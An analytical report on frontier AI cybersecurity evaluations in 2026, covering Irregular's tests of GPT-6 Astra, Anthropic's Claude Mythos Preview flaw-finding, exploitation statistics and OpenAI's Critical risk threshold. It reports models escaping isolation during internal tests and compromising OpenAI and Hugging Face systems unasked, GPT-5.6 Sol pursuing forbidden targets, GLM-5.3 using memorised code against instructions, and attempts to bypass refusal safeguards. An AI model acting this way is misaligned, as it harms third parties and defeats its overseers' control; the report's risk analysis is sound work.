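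Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), it works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. These relationships give it access that outsiders lack, but also a reason to stay on good terms with the companies whose models it tests. The finding that Astra is much more dangerous than Sol isn't obviously flattering to OpenAI, though a developer may also like to see its model described as far more capable.

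Irregular's test environments have also failed before. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had compromised real computer systems during Irregular's tests. Irregular attributed all three companies' incidents to the same problem with the evaluation environment. For the Astra evaluation, it said it used isolated environments with no public internet access, which should also have stopped the models from looking up published flaws.

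### Why Hard can exceed Medium

Astra solved a larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Medium ones, and Sol's rate rose slightly from Easy to Hard. This can happen because Irregular assigns the difficulty labels before any model runs, based on features such as the programming language, how closely experts have already examined the code, how often people have found flaws in it, and how strong its protections are.

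These features are imperfect clues to difficulty. A heavily protected product might contain an overlooked mistake that is easy to exploit, while a less protected one might have no usable flaw at all. Difficulty also changes as vendors repair flaws and researchers publish new techniques, so the label Irregular assigned to a challenge may no longer be accurate a few months later.

Chance could also explain the difference. Irregular's assessment doesn't give the number of Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, but if the percentages are shares of challenges solved, the nine-point gap between Medium and Hard is less than two standard errors for any group sizes consistent with the totals. So there's no good evidence that Hard challenges are easier for Astra than Medium ones, but also little sign that the two labels separate easier challenges from harder ones. Sol's results on Easy challenges weren't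 visibly different from its results on the others.

The Elite result needs similar caution because there were only seven challenges. A model that could solve 35% of challenges of this kind would still have about a 5% chance of failing all seven. Irregular does say more generally that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction can be wrong and recommends reading results across the whole suite. After a run, its staff also examine each solution to judge how much skill it required. The September percentages are based on the predictions, so the overall rise from 34 to 86 is more informative than the rates for each label.

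### New flaws in widely used products

Astra found and exploited several zero-days that Sol did not identify. Because some of them may still be present in products that people use, Irregular describes three in general terms only:

- A flaw in a widely deployed open-source database let an attacker with network access run code with the database server's privileges. It affected several release lines, including the latest at the time.
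- A flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine allowed code execution inside the affected process.
- A flaw in an up-to-date mobile device let an app that had permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

These flaws differ greatly in severity. The database flaw could expose everything the server can reach. The browser flaw would not give an attacker full control of an ordinary browser, because the content sandbox that Irregular turned off for that challenge would be on. The mobile flaw requires a malicious app already on the device.

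These examples are strong evidence of discovery, since no published solution existed for the model to remember. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the companies and projects responsible for the software. Once they fix a flaw, models can no longer exploit it in the latest version of the software, and once the details are public, later models can learn them in training. Irregular therefore says that comparisons are valid only between models tested on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. If a model released next spring solved 120 challenges, that alone would not show that it was better than Astra.

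### Irregular's tests of separate skills

FrontierCyber tests finding a flaw, exploiting it and reaching a goal together, so a failure doesn't show which skill the agent lacked. Irregular's Atomic Challenges try to test skills separately. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* defines an atomic task as one focused on a single problem in one main cyber domain. CyScenarioBench tests whether an agent can combine such tasks in a long attack.

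| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Evasion (avoiding detection) | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

*Average success rates, from Irregular.*

Astra has a perfect score on the atomic tasks in vulnerability research but a success rate of 38% on FrontierCyber. The atomic tasks are narrow and well defined, so scores on them are a poor guide to how often a model will succeed against a product that nobody has prepared for it. Both categories with perfect scores are now saturated.

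Evasion was the only skill that did not improve noticeably. Astra solved 20 of the 22 atomic challenges at least once, and since it never failed in the other two categories, both unsolved challenges must involve evasion. This matters when interpreting the cyber range results, because no security staff were watching those ranges. If these tasks are a fair guide, Astra's ability to break into systems improved much more than its ability to avoid detection. However, the suite is small, so the evasion results could depend heavily on a few tasks.

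Irregular bases the scenarios in *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. It works out which decisions the attackers faced and what each step depended on, then recreates the situation in a new simulated organisation. Some scenarios include monitoring tools that respond to the agent's actions and simulated employees who differ in how alert they are to deception. The agent must choose among several routes and recover from its own mistakes. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that models can't train on them. It concedes that simulated organisations are artificial and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse.

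Astra completed nine of ten scenarios at least once, and Sol completed six. Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts at its nine scenarios, and Sol in 45% of its attempts at its six, with each scenario weighted equally.

Anthropic also included CyScenarioBench in its evaluations of Claude Opus 5. Across its tests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but remained substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. A benchmark that requires both skills can't show this difference. In Anthropic's later tests, Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost every cyber evaluation.

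Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. It is still far below Astra's nine of ten, although the different number of scenarios rules out an exact comparison. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so on this evidence the best open-weight models reached that stage less than eleven months later.

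### BB Arena and the missing source code

On BB Arena, the private web and API test that gives agents no source code, the best score on November 25, 2026, was 22 of 100, compared with Astra's 38% on FrontierCyber. The gap doesn't show how much working without source code lowers scores, because the two tests differ in too many other ways.

One difference is that BB Arena counts a target as solved only if the agent completes all four stages in order. BB Arena credits Claude Opus 5, the leader, with 178 of the 400 stages. Its 22 solved targets account for 88 of those, and the other 90 must come from at least 30 more targets, because an unsolved target can contribute at most three. Opus 5 therefore completed the first stage on at least 52 targets. If one stage had been enough to pass, it would have scored at least 52% instead of 22%, with the same access to source code.

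The models differ too. GPT-6 Astra does not appear in BB Arena's ranking, and the site leaves out 11 configurations because safety refusals stopped them on more than ten targets. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12% of BB Arena's targets and 15% of FrontierCyber's challenges. These scores are close, but they come from different targets and scaffolds, so they don't show whether source code makes a difference.

Many of FrontierCyber's targets are open-source programs, but on phones the agents had to analyse compiled system components. Irregular mentions varying the agent's access to source code as a possible extension.

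It is also unclear how far BB Arena scores reflect general ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 21 targets at about $1.59 each, while Opus 5 solved 22 at about $42 each. On *Cyber Model Arena*, a benchmark from the cloud security company Wiz, the top agent scored 85.8% on API tasks and 65.8% on finding flaws in code, so API tasks are evidently not always as hard as BB Arena's. BB Arena's maker sells training environments and so has an interest in low scores, although that doesn't mean its results are wrong.

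### Comparisons on the same targets

The best evidence on how much access to source code helps comes from AnonVul, where agents tried the same flaws with and without the code and succeeded about 1.6 times as often with it. If access helped Opus 5 by the same ratio on BB Arena, its score would rise from 22 to about 36. But AnonVul's attempts were short and its flaws all involve broken authorization rules, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

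In XBOW's comparison, removing access to the source code mattered less than removing access to the live site. Together, these experiments suggest that source code helps agents a good deal, but that they can often succeed without it.

How much source code helps probably also depends on what the agent has without it. An attacker may see only a remote website's replies, but can usually obtain a compiled copy of a desktop program or a phone's software. That copy contains the program's full behaviour but is hard for people to read. OpenAI's SRE-Bench tests whether models can understand such copies, using 262 compiled programs built from 19 privately developed originals that models can't have seen in training. OpenAI reports that Astra met all six objectives on 99.2% of the compiled programs with four attempts at each, compared with 68.7% for Sol.

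Astra scored more than twice as high on SRE-Bench, where it had no source code, as on Sandbox Bench, where it had the source and scored 45.5%. The scores are not directly comparable, because SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does, while Sandbox Bench tests whether it can find and exploit a flaw. Still, the SRE-Bench result suggests that withholding source code now gives little protection to software that attackers can download.

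A model may also remember source code that the evaluator has withheld. Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on open-source programs into which it had inserted vulnerabilities. According to Pogorelec, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The remembered code gave the model an early clue in some runs and supported an existing finding in others. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Cutting off the internet does not remove this advantage. An experiment on the value of source code would therefore need private programs, as well as the same models, targets and budgets with and without the source code.

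## Claude Mythos Preview: finding and exploiting flaws in deployed software

Some months before Irregular published its FrontierCyber results, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in deployed software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (April 7, 2026) that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing.

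### What Anthropic reported in April

For each open-source project, the agent had the source code and a working copy of the program but no internet connection. It could read the code to look for possible vulnerabilities and run the program to check them. It finished with either a bug report and a proof of concept or a statement that it had found nothing. The model decided which files to examine first, and almost all the discoveries needed no human help after the initial instruction.

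The oldest flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let an attacker crash a machine over the network. Another, in the heavily tested video library FFmpeg, was 16 years old. The OpenBSD search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

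Anthropic could describe only a few of the flaws because over 99% of them were still unpatched. The company hired security contractors to check the model's judgement. They reviewed 198 reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

Some of the evidence on exploitation comes from a separate test on known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had then fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over a Firefox user's computer.

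Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, but not all of them provide a way to take control of a system. It failed to build a working exploit for a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model

Cheng and colleagues write that exploit development was one of the main reasons for the restricted release. They worried most that the model could both turn flaws into exploits and combine several into a complete attack. Anthropic expects such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, but it feared that attackers might benefit first.

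Project Glasswing was meant to let defenders repair important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. By May 22, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures, but Anthropic publishes running totals for its own search of open-source software.

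### How many reports led to repairs

The totals below come from Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard and cover all Claude models, not just Mythos Preview.

| Stage | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

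The stages do not form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without the outside check.

The dashboard does not show how many reports maintainers accepted. It lists 3,635 as "acknowledged", but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this as any response, which could include a rejection. Patches are better evidence of acceptance, and maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. They may also have accepted reports of flaws they had not yet finished patching.

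In May, Anthropic said the number of patches was low because many reports were recent, some repairs went unannounced, and volunteer maintainers were so overloaded that some asked the company to slow down. The age of the reports now explains less of the shortfall. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the dashboard's count from May 22, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had patched 97. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for flaws on the May list, they would cover only about 40% of it after more than five months. The share could be somewhat higher if many of the May reports were duplicates, which Anthropic later removed from its totals.

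The outside firms judged 94% of the findings they reviewed to be valid. These include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the share that was useful is lower.

The model's severity ratings also look less accurate in larger samples than in the April review. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% valid, but only 62.4% both valid and high or critical in severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among flaws scored by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own software, but the outside reviewers also lowered many ratings.

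Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, also questions what share of the findings are valid, because Anthropic's public ledger at the time listed 245 withdrawn entries and only 202 fixed ones. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the report creates a new entry.

### Whether smaller models could have found the same flaws

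Within days of the April announcement, the security company AISLE argued that much of this ability was already widely available. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or cheap models the function that contained one of Anthropic's main examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognised the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One model explained it fully, another came close, and one declared the code secure.

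Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE has a stake in this view because it runs its own system with models from several companies. Fort also offers some evidence from whole projects, reporting that AISLE's system has found more than 180 externally confirmed vulnerabilities in over 30 projects since mid-2025.

The main objection is that AISLE had already chosen where the models should look, which is the hard part in a large codebase. In an online discussion of the article posted by evelinag (2026), one commenter called the results somewhat misleading because the models often received hints as well as the relevant function. Another replied that a good scaffold supplies such hints anyway. Fort acknowledges that he did not test whether the models could find flaws across whole repositories, but argues that cheap models can make up for their weaknesses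 by examining everything.

Having a model read every function in a project is affordable. If a project has 10,000 functions and the model uses 5,000 tokens on each, the total is 50 million tokens, or $5.50 at the price of the cheapest model. But a model that is given one function at a time will miss flaws that depend on several. It may also produce too many false alarms, since wrongly flagging 1% of the safe functions would mean about 100 false reports.

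Fort's later tests suggest that false alarms are a serious problem for small models. He gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs. Repaired functions are unusually hard cases, as the JITVul results also showed, so the rate on ordinary code would probably be lower. Fort takes the errors as a reason to build a better system around the model, but they could equally be a reason to use a stronger model, which can check more of the suspected flaws by trying to exploit them.

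An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving Mythos Preview and several small models the same flaws in two forms: a whole project to search, and only the relevant code, mixed with safe and repaired examples. All the models would need the same scaffold and budget, and the flaws would have to be new to them. Reviewers would judge the reports without knowing which model wrote them. If the small models kept up with Mythos Preview on the isolated code but fell behind on whole projects, choosing where to look would be the hard part. If they kept up on both, AISLE would be right that the strongest model isn't necessary. Repeating the test with a second scaffold would show how much the scaffold contributes.

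Neither company ran this experiment in its April tests. Fort used isolated code and did not test Mythos Preview, while Anthropic searched whole projects but compared only its own models. VulnGym's comparison of four model sizes suggests that model strength matters for tracing flaws through a project, but its agents had a description of the flaw, and it did not include Mythos Preview.

Carlini and colleagues compared Anthropic's models by running each one once on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grading the worst crash it caused at each on a five-level scale. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, roughly two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on whether Anthropic's counts for the two levels overlap. At the top level, full control of the program's flow, Mythos Preview succeeded on ten targets and Opus 4.6 on none. Mythos Preview therefore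 seems better at both finding and exploiting flaws, with the larger gain in exploitation. However, the agents were given entry points to start from, so the test left out part of the search.

### Epoch AI's review

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in its June 2026 review. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single scale and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

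Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and an Anthropic test on financial programs that run on a blockchain. Anthropic supplied some of these results, but AISI's are independent. Epoch AI had to estimate the highest possible score on some benchmarks. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws in the benchmark allow arbitrary code execution with the protections off, so Epoch AI set the maximum at 65%. Epoch AI's results barely changed for any maximum of 50% or more.

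According to the review, some people saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because some early tests used an internal version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Glasswing partners received a much stronger version, which is the newer one in AISI's range results.

In June, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws, so it instead counted the high- and critical-severity flaws that 21 organisations published as CVEs, the standard public records of known vulnerabilities. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

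This rise could mean that Mythos Preview is much better at finding flaws, or only that organisations searched harder. Glasswing's credits paid for a lot of searching, since $100 million would buy 5,000 searches the size of Anthropic's OpenBSD search. Mozilla's tenfold increase is open to the same doubt, unless the company spent about as much effort with each model.

Results on the file-transfer tool curl suggest a smaller gain. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then reported five problems, only one of which was a vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI counts the other four as false positives, while Garrity counts one of them as an ordinary bug. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But curl is among the most closely examined programs, so there may have been little left to find.

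Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further, saying it is "just not true" that the model finds flaws better than others do. Anthropic's crash counts suggest that it does find them better than the company's other models. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust figures they can't check is easier to support, although the company has published more details since he wrote.

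### How many AI-discovered flaws attackers have used

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck report from July 2026, identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with 1.4% of all vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. They had exploited one of 126 published flaws from Anthropic's search.

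Garrity concludes that flaws found with AI are no more likely to attract attackers than other flaws, and that the evidence so far does not support the alarm about AI finding flaws. The first conclusion fits the data, though with only 14 cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The single case from Anthropic's search is even weaker evidence, since it is consistent with a rate as high as 4%.

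These figures cover flaws that AI discovered, whether or not attackers used AI to exploit them. An attacker who used an agent to exploit a flaw that a person had discovered would not appear among the 14.

### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

On November 24, the NCSC, the UK's cyber security authority, described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined tools built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

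According to the NCSC, the agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness and gave attackers no abilities that a typical attacker lacks. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had said three weeks earlier that the surge in discovered flaws had not yet brought a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible, because attackers who use agents to try old weaknesses against more organisations can cause more incidents without exploiting more distinct flaws.

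On December 1, after AISI's Zero Energy results, the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This is consistent with its account from the week before, because the attackers in November were mostly using cheap or resold models on poorly protected targets, while AISI had tested OpenAI's strongest models without their safeguards.

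### Why a low exploitation rate does not show low ability

A flaw is recorded as exploited only if some targets remain unpatched, an attacker tries to exploit it, the attempt succeeds, and someone notices and records it. The share of flaws with recorded exploitation is roughly the product of these four rates. Suppose half the flaws still have unpatched targets, attackers try 10% of those, half of the attempts succeed, and defenders record half of the successes. The recorded rate is then 1.25%. If attackers instead tried 50% but only 10% of the attempts succeeded, the rate would still be 1.25%, although the attackers would be only a fifth as capable.

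Patching lowers the rate for many AI-discovered flaws because defenders usually learn of them first. Anthropic, for example, tells maintainers privately and normally waits for a patch or a deadline before it publishes details. Thousands of its findings remain unpatched, but most are unpublished. Those unpublished flaws are not among VulnCheck's 1,061, and attackers may not know about them.

Attackers also have little reason to use a difficult new exploit when an easier method works. A third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites. The NCSC mentions forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces as easier ways in. An attacker with a valuable zero-day may save it for a few important targets to avoid drawing attention to it.

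The records are incomplete too. VulnCheck can count only exploitation that someone has detected and reported, and Garrity warns that such evidence often appears long after a flaw becomes public. For the exploited flaws added to VulnCheck's list in the first half of 2026, the median delay was 80 days. Many flaws published in May or June therefore had too little time to appear on the list. The data also end before September, when the NCSC began to see more attacks that used agents. By then, publicly released models had largely caught up with Mythos Preview on exploitation tests.

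## OpenAI's Critical designation: how the evidence bears on risk thresholds

Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI has found, but a developer has to decide how to protect a model before attacks happen. Several developers have therefore published safety policies that require stronger protections once a model reaches a set capability threshold. Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to argue later that an expensive new model should be an exception.

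A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not how much harm it is likely to cause once the company has added safeguards. Evaluators therefore usually switch the safeguards off, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

### High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI rates its own models, although it draws on outside tests.

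As published in 2025, the High threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that removes bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a large scale. It can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. (A hardened system is one whose owners have added defences and closed the easy ways in.)

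According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Finding flaws is not enough for either condition. Different kinds of test bear on the different parts.

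| Part of the Critical threshold | Tests that bear on it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown flaws | FrontierCyber, searches of current software | A failure may mean there was nothing to find |
| Building working exploits | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | The agent is told about the flaw |
| Many hardened, real-world systems | FrontierCyber, expert-led tests on current products | Few targets, and no agreed standard for "hardened" |
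| No human intervention | Any test in which nobody helps the agent | People still choose the target and set up the tools |
| Complete attacks from a high-level goal | Zero Energy, CyScenarioBench | Simulated organisations, with few or no active defenders |

The table omits code-reading tests such as VulnGym and RealVuln because they use flaws that someone has already listed. These tests measure a skill that a Critical model would need, but they don't cover most of the threshold.

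OpenAI may yet change these definitions. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, but the September system card still used the two conditions above. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections for each stage from research to use by staff to public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies parts of the company's approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union, and leaves the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

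### How OpenAI reached the rating

OpenAI deployed its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra two days later.

By then, OpenAI's internal capture-the-flag collection and CVE-Bench, which it had used to assess High capability, had become saturated. It retired both and turned to harder tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Another of these, SEC-Bench Pro, measures how well agents find flaws in JavaScript engines, using 183 known vulnerabilities. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably identify which flaw an agent's input had triggered, so it added a second agent to check.

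The most relevant evidence comes from tests by OpenAI's own security experts, who gave Astra the source code of widely used, hardened software and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the research.

In the browser test, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. According to OpenAI's September 1 post, the attack ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some protections in the version people use. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

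In the operating-system test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full administrative control within 12 hours. OpenAI's September 1 post attributes this to a combination of several flaws, while its system card attributes it to one of several flaws the model had found. Either version would show that the model can find and exploit a zero-day.

These tests go well beyond ExploitBench, where the agents already know the flaw. The attack on the official release also included escaping the browser's sandbox, which Irregular's browser challenge left out.

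The experts did tell Astra that its first success was against the wrong build. Without that information, the model might have stopped with an attack that did not work on ordinary users' browsers. This intervention seems a small qualification, because an attacker could easily make the same check, and the experts did not tell Astra how to get past the protections that build lacked.

### Whether Astra meets the conditions

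Irregular agreed that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but reported that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This limit appears to conflict with the browser and operating-system results.

The two findings may rest on different standards. OpenAI's threshold refers to hardened systems, while Irregular wrote about fully hardened ones, and neither the two conditions nor Irregular's assessment gives a measurable definition. A current browser with its normal protections is hardened by most people's standards, but its maker or a government agency could harden it further. The model may also have had more time in one test than in the other. Astra needed 41 hours in total for the official browser, so a shorter attempt would have counted as a failure.

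It is harder to say whether Astra can do this in "many" systems. OpenAI describes only two successes in its expert-led tests. The zero-days from Irregular's tests add some breadth, and one let a person without an account read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. However, Astra failed on most of Irregular's Medium and Hard challenges. It also failed on just over half of the targets in Sandbox Bench, although OpenAI does not rely on the kind of software that benchmark tests as its main defence.

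The published evidence is therefore strong that Astra can find zero-days, build exploits and work without help, but weaker on the breadth that the first condition requires. OpenAI may have tested more targets than it describes. Astra probably qualifies if "many" means a substantial number of important products, but the published results don't support that conclusion if it means most of them.

OpenAI's summary of the rating closely follows the first condition and barely covers complete attacks on networks. The best public evidence on the second condition came three months later, when both Astra models solved Zero Energy. They received only a goal and had to work out the attack themselves, much as the condition describes.

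AISI's view that the result supports a Critical rating for both models is therefore reasonable, even though Zero Energy was an easier target than a well-defended company. On the same range, GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than its predecessor, which OpenAI had already rated Critical, so a lower rating for Astra would be hard to justify on this evidence.

Irregular's finding is compatible with AISI's because it concerns individual products with the strongest protection, while AISI's concerns a whole network. An intruder in a network can often avoid the best-protected product by using a badly configured account or a less protected machine. A model might therefore meet the second condition without being able to break the hardest targets, which a strict reading of the first condition requires.

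### Protections during development and after release

OpenAI's threat model covers attackers who misuse Astra and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. The misuse scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial equipment, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars.

The other danger had already occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) reports that the company's models broke out of their isolation during internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but a Critical model that behaved this way could do more damage.

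During development, OpenAI encrypted copies of Astra, restricted who could use them and monitored everything the model did with tools. It paused work that did not meet the new requirements, and people could stop a task if the monitor raised an alarm. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Constantin estimated that the new monitoring required about 20% extra computing.

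For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and added systems that check conversations and the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. A separate monitor looks for actions the user did not authorise. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the other safeguards would also have to fail. Four private testing companies tried to get around the full set of safeguards and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches did find some bypasses that produced help with exploits, and the company says it has addressed them.

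OpenAI tested whether Astra would act without permission by placing tempting but forbidden targets in a simulation of the ExploitGym environment. Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after an incident of the same kind, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind drew the line

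The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined the danger differently and had no formal cyber threshold. It listed cyber operations as an area that needed further investigation. The concern was a model that could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits or carrying out large intrusions that are hard to detect. It therefore covered exploitation and complete attacks, but not the discovery of individual flaws alone.

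Anthropic still had no formal cyber threshold in February 2026, yet it restricted Claude Mythos Preview two months later. A company can evidently restrict a model without a formal threshold, but outsiders then have no published standard for judging the decision.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This threshold depends on completed attacks, but a model could reach it by helping skilled people carry them out, whereas OpenAI's first condition for Critical excludes human intervention.

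A threshold based on harm comes closer to what people care about, but it is harder to test. Evaluators can check whether a model exploited a browser, but to estimate how much additional harm the model would cause, they also have to predict who would use it, what those people could do without it and how well defenders would respond.

Both texts predate Mythos Preview and show how the companies defined their thresholds in 2025. The thresholds in force in December 2026 may differ. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists periodic revision among the features such policies share.

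### Why exploitation might be the better trigger

There is a good case for basing the strictest measures on a model's ability to exploit flaws and carry out complete attacks, rather than on its ability to find flaws by reading code. A flaw causes no harm until someone exploits it. Maintainers also have to find flaws before they can repair them, so strict limits on code review would take a useful tool away from defenders.

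Tests of code reading are also poor at separating dangerous models from others. In AISLE's test, eight small or cheap models all recognised the FreeBSD flaw when given the right function. A threshold set at that level of skill would cover models anyone can already download, and restricting the newest model would achieve little. Models differ far more in their ability to exploit flaws. In the May ExploitGym study, Mythos Preview exploited about 40 times as many flaws as GLM-5.1.

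The main objection is that a skilled person can finish what a model starts. Suppose a criminal group has an expert who needs a month to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, but the group finds only two suitable flaws a year. If a model finds 20 suitable flaws for the group, the expert can produce 12 exploits a year instead of two, even though the model has built none of them.

How much this matters depends on what limits the attacker. Finding more flaws does little for a group that has few experts and plenty of known flaws to choose from, but it may help a well-funded intelligence service a lot. OpenAI's first condition would not cover either case, because it concerns only what the model can do without people.

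Finding and exploiting are also hard to separate for flaws like the clinic's missing check, which take only one request to exploit. A model that is excellent at finding authorization flaws but poor at exploiting memory bugs could therefore help people steal a lot of data while scoring near zero on ExploitBench.

Giving defenders advanced models before attackers have equally good ones protects people only if someone repairs the flaws defenders find and users install the repairs. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a short period in which defenders have this head start. By November, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws reported through Anthropic's search. If repairs are the bottleneck, more findings will help defenders less than people assume when they make the usual reply that defenders need the same ability to find flaws first.

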